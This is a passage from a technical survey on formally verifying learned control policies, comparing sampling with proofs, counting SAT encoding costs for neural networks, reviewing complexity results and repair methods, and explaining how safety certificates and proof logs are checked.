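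Solvers can be slow to find very short failures. In the 2022 experiments of Vinzent and colleagues, bounded model checking took 57 seconds to find a one-step failure in a delivery truck policy with 16 neurons per layer, and 20,548 seconds with 32. A simulator runs one step almost instantly, although it still has to draw a starting state that leads to the failure. The experiments also included a small racing task, on which a program that listed every state the policy could reach needed less than a second per policy. Predicate abstraction proved nothing on that task until the predicates distinguished every state. On all the larger tasks, though, listing the states used up the 4 gigabytes of memory.

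The verifier was most useful for the seven teachers in the upper row of the table, which had no failures in simulation. Simulation can only bound their failure rate, but the verifier proved that four of them cannot fail from any initial state, under any outcome the model allows. The other three remain undecided. Putrich and colleagues make a similar point in defence of their timings. Their largest gains were for students that the verifier proved safe, which sampling could not have done.

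On one transport task, the verifier proved a regression student safe although its teacher was unsafe. The teacher failed in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled runs. Regression may help in such cases because the student is trained on how strongly the teacher scores against an unsafe action, not only on which action the teacher prefers. But regression students did much worse on average at reaching the goal, and a policy can be safe without reaching it, for example by driving in circles forever. Choosing the best student for each task, by safety first and then performance, gave 4 safe policies, 7 unsafe ones and 15 timeouts. On average, 82 per cent of runs reached the goal.

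### Policies with a clean record

In an earlier study, Jain and colleagues (2024) sampled controllers before verifying them, the order that these results suggest. They trained tree ensembles to imitate neural policies, ran the candidates from 10,000 random start states, and discarded every policy that failed. They then ran the verifier on the remaining policies, with a limit of 12 hours. They sampled and verified the neural teachers in the same way.

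The tree ensembles matched their teachers closely on most tasks. In almost every comparison they were faster to verify, often by orders of magnitude. Several proofs for tree ensembles took only seconds, while the verifier timed out on their teachers. Much of this speed came from Veritas, the solver made for tree ensembles. It was at least ten times as fast as the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi on the same queries, except on the smallest block-stacking tasks.

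Jain and colleagues also encoded the policies for nuXmv, a widely used general model checker that offers bounded model checking, k-induction and IC3. For tree ensembles, policy predicate abstraction did better than nuXmv on block stacking and most of the transport tasks. On the Airbus task and a transport task with an extra input, the two were roughly equal when the policy could choose any action, but some nuXmv settings were faster when it could choose only applicable actions. nuXmv's built-in predicate abstraction, which does not focus on the policy's own moves, ran out of memory on every task.

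For neural policies, the only result nuXmv produced was finding unsafe paths in the transport domain. Verification may have found failures that sampling missed, because the researchers had already discarded every policy that failed in the test runs. But the policies could choose only applicable actions in those runs, and the failures might occur only without that restriction.

Restricting a policy to legal moves can reverse the verdict. In *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024) checked a neural policy for the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, with and without this restriction. When the policy could choose any move, the verifier proved it safe after 15,789 seconds. When it had to choose a legal move, the verifier found a failure after 12,263 seconds. The unrestricted policy probably sometimes chose an impossible move, which ended the run before anything unsafe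 could happen. The proof was correct but of little use. A simulation that counted only unsafe states would be misleading in the same way, but one that also recorded how often the policy solved the puzzle would probably have revealed the problem.

Jain and colleagues also tested controllers for Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with distance sensors. Earlier work had checked only whether the robot would drive into a wall directly in front of it. Jain and colleagues checked whether it would ever hit a wall that started K steps away. For a neural policy that had passed the one-step check, proof time stayed the same as K grew, because the verifier found a small reason for safety that did not depend on distance. A second neural policy had failed the one-step check, but the trees trained to imitate it were safe because they turned in the last step, where the neural policy drove on. The researchers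 call this difference a coincidence of training.

The robot's sensor readings change in a nonlinear way, so the model replaces them with a range of possible readings. This is an over-approximation, so an unsafe path may exist only in the model. The model also could not generate simulated runs, so the researchers trained and selected the trees on randomly generated states. This task therefore lacks the comparison between whole runs and proofs that was possible on the other tasks.

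### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

ReachECO, the box-based procedure by Kresse and colleagues, uses a failed proof to decide how to change a weightless controller, whose action is constant within each cell. When a box might touch an unsafe state, the program repairs the controller as follows:

1. Look for another action in the failing box that avoids the unsafe states.
2. If there is none, go back one step and look for an action there after which every resulting box still has a safe action. Keep going back, one step at a time, until such a plan exists.
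3. Combine the plans from all the failing boxes, using a constraint solver to choose one action per cell. If two plans need different actions in the same cell and no compromise works, go back further.
4. Change the controller and resume the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the change could affect.

The search goes back from the last step because a correction there may come too late to prevent a collision. It resembles a safety game in that it alternates between choosing some action and checking every resulting box, but it covers only the part of the state space around a failure. The program either produces a repaired controller with a proof or reports "unknown". If the boxes stop growing, the proof covers runs of any length. The repair is a small extra circuit that adds a stored correction in the listed cells and leaves the controller unchanged elsewhere.

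For the cruise control task, Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers and started the analysis from about 96 per cent of the closing situations in which braking could still prevent a crash. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for runs of any length. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so the repairs did not make the controllers worse at their task. Other methods of repair gave these results:

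| Method | Knows when a crash is unavoidable | Proof obtained | Seconds | Share of policy changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 | 8% |
| Retraining on failures, box-based verifier | yes | yes | 25 | 97% |
| Retraining on failures, standard neural network | yes | yes | 1,760 | 48% |
| ReachECO | no | yes | 19 | 13% |
| Retraining in simulation (STLGym) | no | no | 47 | 41% |

The last row shows that failures are hard to remove by further training alone. After 200,000 more training steps, every controller still failed at least once in simulation, and the reward of some fell sharply. Three of the four rows with proofs depend on a formula for when a crash becomes unavoidable. Such a formula exists for a braking car but may not exist for a more complicated system. ReachECO could work without it, and in a smaller version of the task, learning when crashes were unavoidable as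 it ran cut its time from 163 seconds to 29.

In the docking task, a spacecraft approaches a fixed point. This task is especially useful because the researchers sampled each controller from starting positions both in the region that the proof had to cover and on a circle 130 metres from the docking point, which includes positions outside that region.

| Controller | Safe runs from the circle | Safe runs from the region | Cells changed | Proof |
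|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 5 | after 0.25 hours |
| 2 | 95.6% | 100% | 0 | after 0.38 hours |
| 3 | 96.0% | 75.9% | 3,309 | after 1.09 hours |
| Neural network from a verification competition | 95.2% | 100% | – | none |

Controller 2 passed verification unchanged but failed in more than 4 per cent of the runs from the wider circle. Those failures do not contradict the proof, since they began outside the region it covers. Controller 3 failed in about a quarter of the runs from the region itself, so sampling alone could reject it. Its repair changed less than a thousandth of a per cent of its cells. Sampling found no failures for controller 1 from either set of starting positions, but the proof succeeded only after the program had changed five cells.

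Sampling and verification disagreed most clearly on Car2D, a task in which a simulated car has to steer past two obstacles to a goal. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 rollouts, but the reachability analysis reported a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, and the repaired version passed.

Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the original controller could have hit an obstacle. Some of the cells that the program changed lie in regions that the sampled runs almost never entered, so the runs may have missed a rare failure. A controller that fails on average once in a thousand runs has a 37 per cent chance of completing a thousand runs without a failure. But the failed proof may also be a false alarm. The boxes contain states that the car can never enter, and the researchers describe their bounds on the dynamics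 as relatively coarse. The failed proof gives a box that might contain a collision, but not a counterexample, which would be a starting state and a run that anyone could replay.

An engineer who wanted to keep the original controller could look for a real collision, focusing on starting states that lead towards the flagged box, since the alarm occurs after only three steps. Smaller boxes or tighter bounds on the dynamics might instead make the alarm disappear, which would prove the original controller safe. Changing the 39 cells took less than a minute and removed the need to determine whether the alarm was real.

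## Where encoding cost and scale stop the method for neural networks

Most of the policies with proofs in those studies consist of gates, lookup tables or decision trees. An ordinary neural network multiplies numbers by learned weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. The difficulty of Boolean elimination for such a network depends on four quantities: the number of clauses for one step, the number of auxiliary variables to eliminate, the size of the formula for the resulting set of states, and the number of steps to the fixed point. These quantities do not rise together, so a low clause count doesn't guarantee that elimination will finish.

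### Counting the clauses

Take a network with 4 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and one output, in which every number has 8 bits. It has 4 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 1 = 4,416 weights, and each weight takes one multiplication per step. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers combines every bit of one with every bit of the other and then adds up the rows:

| Part | Number | Clauses each | Clauses |
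|---|---|---|---|
| AND gates | 64 | 3 | 192 |
| Full adders (add three bits) | 48 | 14 | 672 |
| Half adders (add two bits) | 8 | 7 | 56 |
| Whole multiplier | | | 920 |

The multiplications therefore take about 4 million clauses (4,416 weights × 920 clauses each) and introduce about 780,000 auxiliary variables. Adding each product to a 22-bit running total takes another 308 clauses per weight, or about 1.4 million. The ReLUs add fewer than 10,000 clauses. These counts are calculated from a textbook circuit, not measured on a published encoding.

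The count is too high for a trained network because its weights are fixed. Multiplying by a known weight requires no AND gates, and no row of adders for any 0 in the weight. For example, 5x is x + 4x, which takes one row of adders instead of seven. An 8-bit weight contains four 1s on average, so it needs three rows and about 315 clauses, roughly a third of the general figure. Subtraction saves more, since 7x is 8x − x. Weights that are 0 or a power of two need no adders at all. With the running totals included, the network still needs between two and three million clauses per step.

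### One query against a whole set

A formula of that size may still be easy for a single SAT query. Once the solver has chosen values for the 32 input bits, the clauses force the value of every gate, so testing one input takes a single pass through the formula. The query includes a condition, such as "the output exceeds 200". If the values of a few input bits already contradict this condition, the solver can rule out millions of inputs at once. If the condition can be met, the solver can stop at the first input that meets it.

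Elimination must produce a formula that is correct for every next state. Thousands of gates can be manageable, as Brauer and colleagues showed with their microcontroller formulas. But the result may have no short description, as with the twenty pairs, and training a network does not favour sets with short formulas. Multiplication may also be a problem, since the BDD-based checkers that Abdulla and colleagues tried could not handle it.

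The example network also shows that the clause count is a poor guide to the size of the state space. Four 8-bit inputs allow 2³² states, or about 4.3 billion. A processor that evaluates the policy a million times per second can cover them all in 72 minutes, and a record of the states reached fits into 512 megabytes. If only a few disturbances are possible, running the loop on every state would probably be faster than any form of elimination. Two more inputs would add 128 weights, or 3 per cent, but enumeration would take about nine years.

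Bounded model checking needs a copy of the network for each step, so a hundred steps take well over 200 million clauses. Computing images one at a time avoids the copies, but each round starts from the set the previous round produced, which may have become much harder to describe.

### What the complexity results cover

Better software would not remove all of this difficulty. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. It is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. SAT is the standard example. Every known algorithm for NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

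For a ReLU network with exact arithmetic, the basic question is whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output that satisfies others. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, with output 0. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can quickly check whether such an input exists for that pattern. A pattern that passes this check is therefore a short proof that the answer is yes. The example network has 128 ReLUs, so it has up to 2¹²⁸ patterns.

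*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs flaws in the original proof that reachability is NP-complete, and identifies the number of ReLUs as the source of the hardness. The problem stays NP-hard even if the weights and biases take only three values, of different signs. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem remains in NP for every piecewise linear activation function.

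Real controllers round their numbers, and many use only a few bits. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that verifying such quantised networks against bit-vector conditions, which can refer to single bits of the output, is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, including formulas that alternate ∃ and ∀. The theorem seems to imply that rounding makes verification harder. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that this is usually not so:

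| Network | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, fixed-point format chosen separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, floating-point format chosen separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

The higher complexity requires both bit-vector conditions and a number format given as a separate part of the problem. The format's width is written in binary, so twenty binary digits can specify numbers a million bits long, and Henzinger and colleagues' proof uses such widths. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump to the richer conditions in their introduction, but their own result for already quantised networks shows that the conditions alone do not cause it. A finished controller with 8-bit weights belongs in the first row.

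The results above concern a single decision. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a ReLU network, at most four neurons wide, that receives its own output as its next input, as in a closed loop. Deciding whether the network reaches a given region within T steps is NP-complete if running time is measured against T itself, and NEXP-complete, which is far harder, if it is measured against the number of digits in T. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve it in every case. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) had already proved undecidability for loops with a trivial environment and a controller with three inputs and three outputs.

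These undecidability proofs turn the loop into a general-purpose computer. In Bournez and colleagues' construction, the base-4 digits of one number hold the computer's memory, with 1 standing for 0 and 3 for 1. This requires exact numbers of unlimited length, whereas an 8-bit number has room for only four such digits. A loop with finitely many bits has finitely many states, so exhaustive search would eventually settle the question. Bournez and colleagues conclude that, in practice, the computation needed for verification grows with the number of steps, and that making a network narrower does not prevent this. Their networks are worst cases built to be hard to verify, and a trained controller may be much easier.

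### Networks with one-bit weights

A binarised network avoids multiplication by restricting weights and activations to +1 and −1. The product of an input and a weight is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. A neuron outputs +1 if enough of its inputs agree with their weights, so each neuron becomes a cardinality constraint, a condition of the form "at least k of these n literals are true". Because the weights are constants, each literal is the input variable if its weight is +1 or the variable's negation if its weight is −1, and no gate is needed to compute agreement.

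Encodings of such constraints differ enormously in size. For a neuron with 64 inputs that needs at least 32 agreements, the counts are roughly:

| Encoding | Clauses |
|---|---|
| One clause for every set of 33 inputs, requiring at least one agreement | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Running count, with a variable for "at least j of the first i agree" | 6,000 |
| Sorting network | 3,300 |
| Adders that compute the total in binary | 840 |

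These figures also come from arithmetic. The smallest encoding is not necessarily the fastest to solve. With a running count or a sorting network, the solver can usually detect from a partial assignment that too few agreements remain possible. With binary adders, it may have to guess many more bits before reaching a contradiction. If the example network had one-bit weights and 32 input bits, sorting networks would need about 280,000 clauses for both hidden layers, around a tenth as many as in the 8-bit version.

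Henzinger and colleagues report that SAT solvers could verify binarised networks "of decent size", but say these networks are not very common in practice. They are even rarer as controllers. According to Kresse and Lampert, earlier work on one-bit policies either dealt with tasks that have a small set of actions or binarised only part of the network. Although binarising a network reduces the number of clauses, it doesn't reduce the number of state bits.

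### Few gates, long solving times

Kresse and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of how SAT solving scales on small learned circuits. They tested logic gate networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates. One property they checked was fairness, which requires that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, cannot receive different predictions when the network is confident about one of them. The formula therefore contains two copies of the network. They used the SAT solver Kissat, with a limit of eight hours, to search for the lowest confidence at which the network was fair.

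Solving time depended on the dataset as well as the size of the network. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, each query on a network with 900 gates took under 10 seconds. On the German Credit data, the search finished for networks with up to 100 gates per layer, but almost always ran out of time for larger ones. A network with 150 gates per layer has only 450 gates, half as many as the COMPAS network, and at most 1,800 gate clauses per copy. German Credit has twice as many features as COMPAS, and four of them are numerical, compared with one in COMPAS. Kresse and colleagues suggest that numerical inputs slow the solver down.

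Widening the last layer raised the solving time substantially, while widening the earlier layers had little effect. The sorting networks that count the output bits may explain this. A common construction for sorting 128 bits takes 1,471 comparators, or 8,826 clauses, more than twice the maximum number of clauses for all 900 gates of the largest network. On the Adult census data, keeping the last layer at 150 gates instead of 300 lowered accuracy only from 83.4 to 82.6 per cent. For a controller of this type, a narrow output layer therefore looks like a way to reduce solving time with little loss of accuracy.

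These results concern pairs of inputs and their outputs, with no environment or repeated steps, and the solver never had to eliminate a variable. Kresse and colleagues name controllers as future work.

### Checking the arithmetic that actually runs

For networks with more than one bit per weight, an SMT solver for bit-vectors can check the exact arithmetic. Henzinger and colleagues made the solver's formulas smaller by estimating the range of every value in the network. If a sum can never be negative, its ReLU has no effect, so the formula can omit it. If a sum always lies between 0 and 37, six bits are enough to store it. They also removed redundant bit-level constraints. Together, these changes made verification up to three orders of magnitude faster on two standard tests of robustness to small input changes.

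Bit-exact checking matters because a property that holds in exact arithmetic can fail after rounding. The function x/(1 + |x|) never falls as x increases, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit implementation does. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, and a slightly larger input gives about 0.93749994. The study ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent and a wrong one on 3 per cent. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

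### Verifiers that avoid Boolean arithmetic

Specialised neural verifiers handle much larger networks by treating the numbers as real and reasoning about lines instead of bits. Suppose a network with an input x between −1 and 1 outputs

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 and stays there. To prove that it never exceeds 0.6, a verifier could bound the two ReLUs separately. The first term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so this proves only that the output is at most 1.

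Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. Here, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least (x − 0.5)/2. Subtracting the second bound from the first cancels x and lowers the bound on the output to 0.75, which is still too high. The verifier then splits the problem according to whether the first ReLU is on, a method called branch and bound. If x is at most 0, both ReLUs output 0. If x is at least 0, the first outputs x and the second at least x − 0.5, so the output is at most 0.5 and the requirement holds in both branches.

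In the worst case, every ReLU doubles the number of branches. But good bounds often settle a branch long before the verifier splits every ReLU, and a graphics processor can calculate bounds for many branches at once. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the 2025 edition of the main competition for such tools, which had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. NeuralSAT adds the clause learning of SAT solvers, with Boolean variables for whether each ReLU is on. For the example network, that would mean 128 Boolean variables, compared with 780,000 for the multipliers.

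Manino and colleagues say the best verifiers can handle more than a million neurons for some properties, including robustness. However, most of these tools prove properties of idealised networks without rounding, and Henzinger and colleagues cite an attack that used rounding errors to fool a network already proved robust. PyRAT is an exception, since its developers designed it to account for floating-point errors. The linear method fails for networks with very few bits, because rounding turns the ReLU's slope into a staircase with a separate case for each step.

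The competition also tests only single evaluations of a network. Of the tools that took part, CORA and NNV can also analyse closed loops. In a closed loop, a verifier encloses the possible next states in a simple shape and uses that shape as the input to the next step, so any overestimate carries over. If the true set kept its width while each enclosure added 10 per cent, the computed set would be almost ten times as wide as the true one after 24 steps. Marzari and colleagues report that this overestimate grows with the horizon, and that splitting the set to reduce it limits the size of the systems that such methods can handle. If the requirement concerns a sequence of events, the verifier may also have to track how much of the sequence has happened, which can make the model exponentially larger.

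### What an easier controller costs

One way to avoid all this arithmetic is to train a policy that has none. Kresse and Lampert compared their lookup-table controllers with ordinary networks on five simulated robots. The table gives the median total reward over ten trained policies:

| Task | Full-precision network | Network with 2- or 3-bit weights | 1,024 tables per layer | 256 tables per layer |
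|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 4,700 | 5,700 | 4,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 10,500 | 7,500 | 7,100 |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 1,900 | 3,100 | 3,300 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,000 | 6,100 | 5,700 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 4,700 | 5,000 | 4,600 |

With 1,024 tables per layer, performance fell only on HalfCheetah, where the robot still learned to run but more slowly. A much larger controller, with 16,384 tables per layer and finer inputs, raised the HalfCheetah reward to more than 10,300. At the earlier count of 64 clauses per table, that controller needs up to 2.1 million clauses, close to the count for the 8-bit network. So on a task that needs a larger controller, restoring performance can eliminate the saving in clauses.

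The Humanoid policy keeps nearly all its reward with at most 131,072 clauses for its tables, but quantifier elimination would still be infeasible. The policy takes 376 measurements as input, which comes to 2,256 bits even at six bits each. On average the trained policies ignored about 100 of the measurements, but the robot's motion may still depend on them, so they can't simply be left out of the model. The physics, with all its multiplications, would also need to be encoded. Kresse and Lampert did not attempt to verify these controllers.

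Distillation, which trains a simpler policy to imitate the original, reduces performance slightly on some tasks and greatly on others. Jain and colleagues' tree ensembles mostly matched their neural teachers, but the formula networks with the most proofs reached the goal far less often than their teachers did.

Coarser inputs reduce the number of cases. Reading each of the example network's four inputs with 4 bits instead of 8 would leave 65,536 different inputs, few enough to list in a table. This often seems to do little harm to performance, since the lookup-table controllers distinguish only 64 levels per measurement and match full-precision networks on four of the five tasks. But coarse readings don't simplify the system being controlled. If a tank's sensor reports whole metres, the level still changes by centimetres, so the model has to either track the exact level or allow for every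 level within a metre, which can produce false alarms.

Training for verifiability keeps the neural network but makes it easier to analyse. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) compute enclosures of the reachable states in every round of training, using the linear bounds that α,β-CROWN uses. The training objective penalises enclosures that overlap obstacles, miss the goal or are large. Because the bounds are differentiable, the program can calculate how to change each weight to tighten them.

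The test systems were a simple vehicle with three state variables and a flying robot with six. The vehicle's network had hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 neurons, and the vehicle avoided two obstacles for 24 steps in both the simulated runs and the enclosures. The flying robot did the same for 20 steps. A linear policy for the vehicle also avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its enclosures were so loose that they touched one, and avoidance was not proved. Even these small networks would need large Boolean encodings. At the general count of 920 clauses per weight, the vehicle's 1,104 weights would take about a million clauses and the flying robot's 2,520 about 2.3 million.

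Training for tighter bounds appears to reduce performance only slightly. In one comparison, two policies behaved almost identically in simulation, but the one trained with a strong penalty on volume had much tighter enclosures. However, the comparison covers only one task. The penalties also make a proof more likely but do not guarantee one. Chaudhury and colleagues suggest training separate policies for different sets of starting states if one policy fails.

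Penalising changes between successive enclosures also led to a proof without a time limit for another version of the vehicle task. The enclosure after 23 steps lay inside the one after 22, so once the vehicle enters the step-22 enclosure, it can never leave. But that enclosure is about 5.5 units long and the goal region is only 1 unit across, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal, not that it stays at the goal.

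## Checking the certificate and what it leaves out

A claim that a controller is "verified safe" usually rests on the output of a large, heavily optimised program, which may contain bugs. If the program also supplies an inductive invariant, a reader can check the result without trusting the program or knowing how it searched. However, the check covers only the formula, which may not match the running system.

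### Three queries

For the careful water tank, the invariant is ¬h ∨ ¬l, which allows levels 0, 1 and 2. The reader gives a SAT solver three queries, none of which should have a solution:

| Query | For the tank | What a solution would be |
|---|---|---|
| Init ∧ ¬I | (¬h ∧ ¬l) ∧ (h ∧ l) | An initial state outside the invariant |
| I ∧ T ∧ ¬I′ | (¬h ∨ ¬l) ∧ T ∧ (h′ ∧ l′) | A step that leaves the invariant |
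| I ∧ Bad | (¬h ∨ ¬l) ∧ (h ∧ l) | An unsafe state inside the invariant |

I is the invariant, I′ is the same formula applied to the next state, and T is the eight clauses of the careful tank. If none of the three queries has a solution, every run, however long, starts inside the invariant, stays there and never reaches an unsafe state.

Leaving out any of the three queries would allow a worthless certificate to pass. A formula that no state satisfies fails only the first query. A formula that allows all four levels fails only the third. The formula ¬h, which allows levels 0 and 1, fails only the second, because rain at level 0 takes the tank to level 2. The tank is still safe, so a failed query refutes the certificate but does not prove the controller unsafe.

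The reader should build T from the policy and the dynamics instead of accepting the tool's version. If T contains contradictory clauses, the second query may have no solution for almost any set, so the encoding tests described earlier matter here too.

### Proof logs for the answer "no solution"

All three queries should return "no solution", which is harder to check than a solution. Anyone can check a solution by substituting its values. To support "no solution", a solver can write a proof log that lists the clauses it derived, ending with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. A separate program then checks each line.

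For the tank's second query, the log can consist of the clause l and the empty clause. To check l, the program sets l to 0 and follows the consequences. With h′ and l′ both 1, the clause l ∨ ¬w ∨ ¬l′ requires w = 0, while l ∨ w ∨ ¬h′ requires w = 1. This contradiction means l must be 1. Then ¬l ∨ h ∨ ¬h′ requires h = 1, but the invariant requires h = 0, so the query has no solution.

The checker never searches, so it can be much simpler than the solver. Researchers have proved some checkers correct, and *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024) notes that such a checker can run in about the same time as the solver. The logs can exceed 100 gigabytes, as they did for a few solver runs in 2014, according to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT*.

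Proof logs are now routine. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* for 2026 requires them from every entrant in the main track and offers a choice of three proof checkers, each with a verified checking pipeline. The competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* disqualify a solver for one wrong answer or incorrect proof. Someone who receives a safety certificate can therefore ask for logs of all three queries with little extra work.

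### Certificates from model checkers

Model checkers do not always produce an invariant over the original state bits. A k-induction proof, for example, relies on several consecutive states. *Stratified Certification for k-Induction* (2022) converts such a proof into a witness circuit that contains an ordinary inductive invariant. The witness circuit simulates the original circuit but may allow more behaviours.

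The Hardware Model Checking Competition made certificates mandatory in 2024, using an extended form of this idea. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes five SAT checks on the witness circuit that certifies a safe verdict. Two check that the witness circuit's property is inductive. The other three check that the witness circuit covers the original's initial states and transitions, and that its property implies the original one. For an unsafe verdict, the certificate is a failing run, which a simulator replays.

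Checking took less time than solving. Validating every certificate from the winner, rIC3, added 34 per cent to its total time on the 248 problems it solved, and validation added between 2 and 66 per cent for the other entrants. The witness circuits were on average 1.74 times as large as the originals. Entrants told the organisers that writing a correct model checker had taken far more work than adding certificates.

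A few checks are still hard. In a benchmark set by Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025), rIC3 verified one system in under 14 minutes, but the SAT solver MiniSat could not complete one of the certificate checks in ten hours. The difficulty may be due more to MiniSat, an old solver, than to the certificates, since no check in the 2024 competition exceeded its ten-hour limit with a newer solver.

The requirement catches errors. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that in that year's tracks for circuits described bit by bit, 9 of 992 certificates for "safe" answers were incorrect, as were 23 of 833 failing runs. A verdict with an incorrect certificate may still be right, but it is unsupported. Certificates of safety were not yet mandatory for models that operate on whole binary numbers, a natural format for a controller that does arithmetic.

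The test for neural network verifiers is weaker. Kaulen and colleagues write that the organisers of their competition generally don't know the right answer in advance. If the tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the network's output on the supplied input confirms it. If every tool wrongly reports that a property holds, this procedure cannot reveal the mistake. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds on the basis of sampling, which its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". Readers should check whether a tool's "verified" result rests on a proof or on sampling.

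### Why an elimination result is harder to check

Suppose a program returns G(Y) as the result of eliminating X from ∃X F(X, Y). For this result to be exact, G must contain every state in the image and no others.

To check that G contains the whole image, the reader runs one SAT query for each clause C of G, to see whether F ∧ ¬C has no solution. The tank's first image has the clauses h′ ∨ l′ and ¬h′ ∨ ¬l′, so this takes two queries, which show that no first step leads to level 0 or level 3.

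Showing that G contains nothing else requires finding a predecessor for every state in G. For the tank, a dry step leads to level 1 and a wet step leads to level 2, which completes the check. With thirty state bits, G may contain a billion states. The claim has the form "for every Y in G there is an X", which a single SAT query cannot express.

*Verification Of Partial Quantifier Elimination* (Goldberg, 2023) describes a checker, VerPQE, that has this difficulty. VerPQE confirms that the original formula implies every clause of the result, and then that each clause the solver removed is redundant. The redundancy check works much like Goldberg's simpler elimination algorithm and has the same weakness, since it may have to block a great many assignments to Y with long clauses.

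On random formulas with 70 variables, VerPQE took 1 second on average. With 80 variables it took 11.5 seconds, and with 85 it took 98 seconds, although the solver had needed at most 0.03 seconds to produce the results. Goldberg puts the practical limit for such formulas at 70 to 80 variables. On larger formulas from hardware, six of seven checks in one sample timed out after ten minutes. But in another sample, where no assignments needed blocking, VerPQE checked results for formulas with up to 259,086 clauses in under half a second. The number of variables is therefore a poor predictor of checking time unless the formula is hard.

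### Which side an approximation errs on

An over-approximation is enough to prove safety, so a safety proof needs only the half of the check that takes less computation. *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* likewise notes that its certificates for polyhedra do not show that a projection is exact, and that soundness does not require this. The policy can also be over-approximated. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) does this with a neural network verifier and uses the result to derive safety guarantees for aircraft collision avoidance networks.

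An under-approximation omits some reachable states, and the omitted ones may be unsafe. Suppose an enumerator analyses the faulty tank policy but stops after finding one successor of each state, always the dry one. It goes from level 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 back to 1. It then finds nothing new and returns levels 0, 1 and 2, none of which is an overflow. The formula for this set, ¬h ∨ ¬l, is the same one that proves the careful policy safe. The second of the three queries, run with the faulty policy's clauses in T, finds the missing step from level 1 to level 3 in the rain.

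An elimination that stops early gives a set that is too large if clauses are missing and too small if cubes are missing, as with the two phases of Brauer and colleagues' method. When the claim covers runs of any length, the three queries detect a set that is too small. A claim about only the first k steps has no single invariant to test, so the reader needs a query for each step to confirm that no transition from one set leads outside the next.

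### From the formula to the machine

A certificate can pass every check and still describe the wrong system. Each of the following faults makes the careful tank overflow, although its proof remains valid for the model:

| Gap | How the careful tank overflows |
|---|---|
| Wrong dynamics | The drain is blocked, so the level no longer falls when the pump is off. Rain at level 2 then raises it to 3. |
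| Omitted disturbance | Someone adds a unit of water with a hose during a wet step at level 0, while the pump is running. |
| Sensor error | The sensor reads level 1 as 0, so the pump runs in the rain. |
| Behaviour between steps | At level 2, all the rain falls before the tank has drained. The level touches 3 and is back at 2 by the next reading. |
| Arithmetic | The program computes level 1 as 0.99999 and cuts off the decimals, so the pump runs in the rain. |
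| Later change | An update replaces the careful policy with the faulty one. |

An engineer can close some of these gaps by enlarging the model. For example, the engineer can treat sensor error as another disturbance by adding a variable for the reading and clauses that limit how far it can differ from the true level. If the reading can be one level too low, the careful policy becomes unsafe, and only a policy that never pumps is safe.

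Some methods consider such errors from the start. Abate, Bessa and colleagues, in *Automated Formal Synthesis of Provably Safe Digital Controllers for Continuous Plants*, account for finite-precision arithmetic when constructing a controller for a physical system with linear dynamics. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, treat errors in sensing, actuation and computation as an opponent's moves in a game and look for proofs that hold over unlimited time.

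The old invariant may still hold after the policy changes. For example, a policy that never pumps also keeps the tank within levels 0 to 2, so the three queries succeed with the new policy's clauses in T, and no new search is needed. Even an update meant only to make the program faster needs a new check. In a comparison presented at SPLASH (2025), a programming conference, tools that lower numerical precision based on test runs exceeded the permitted error by up to nine orders of magnitude.

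### Verified networks that failed through rounding

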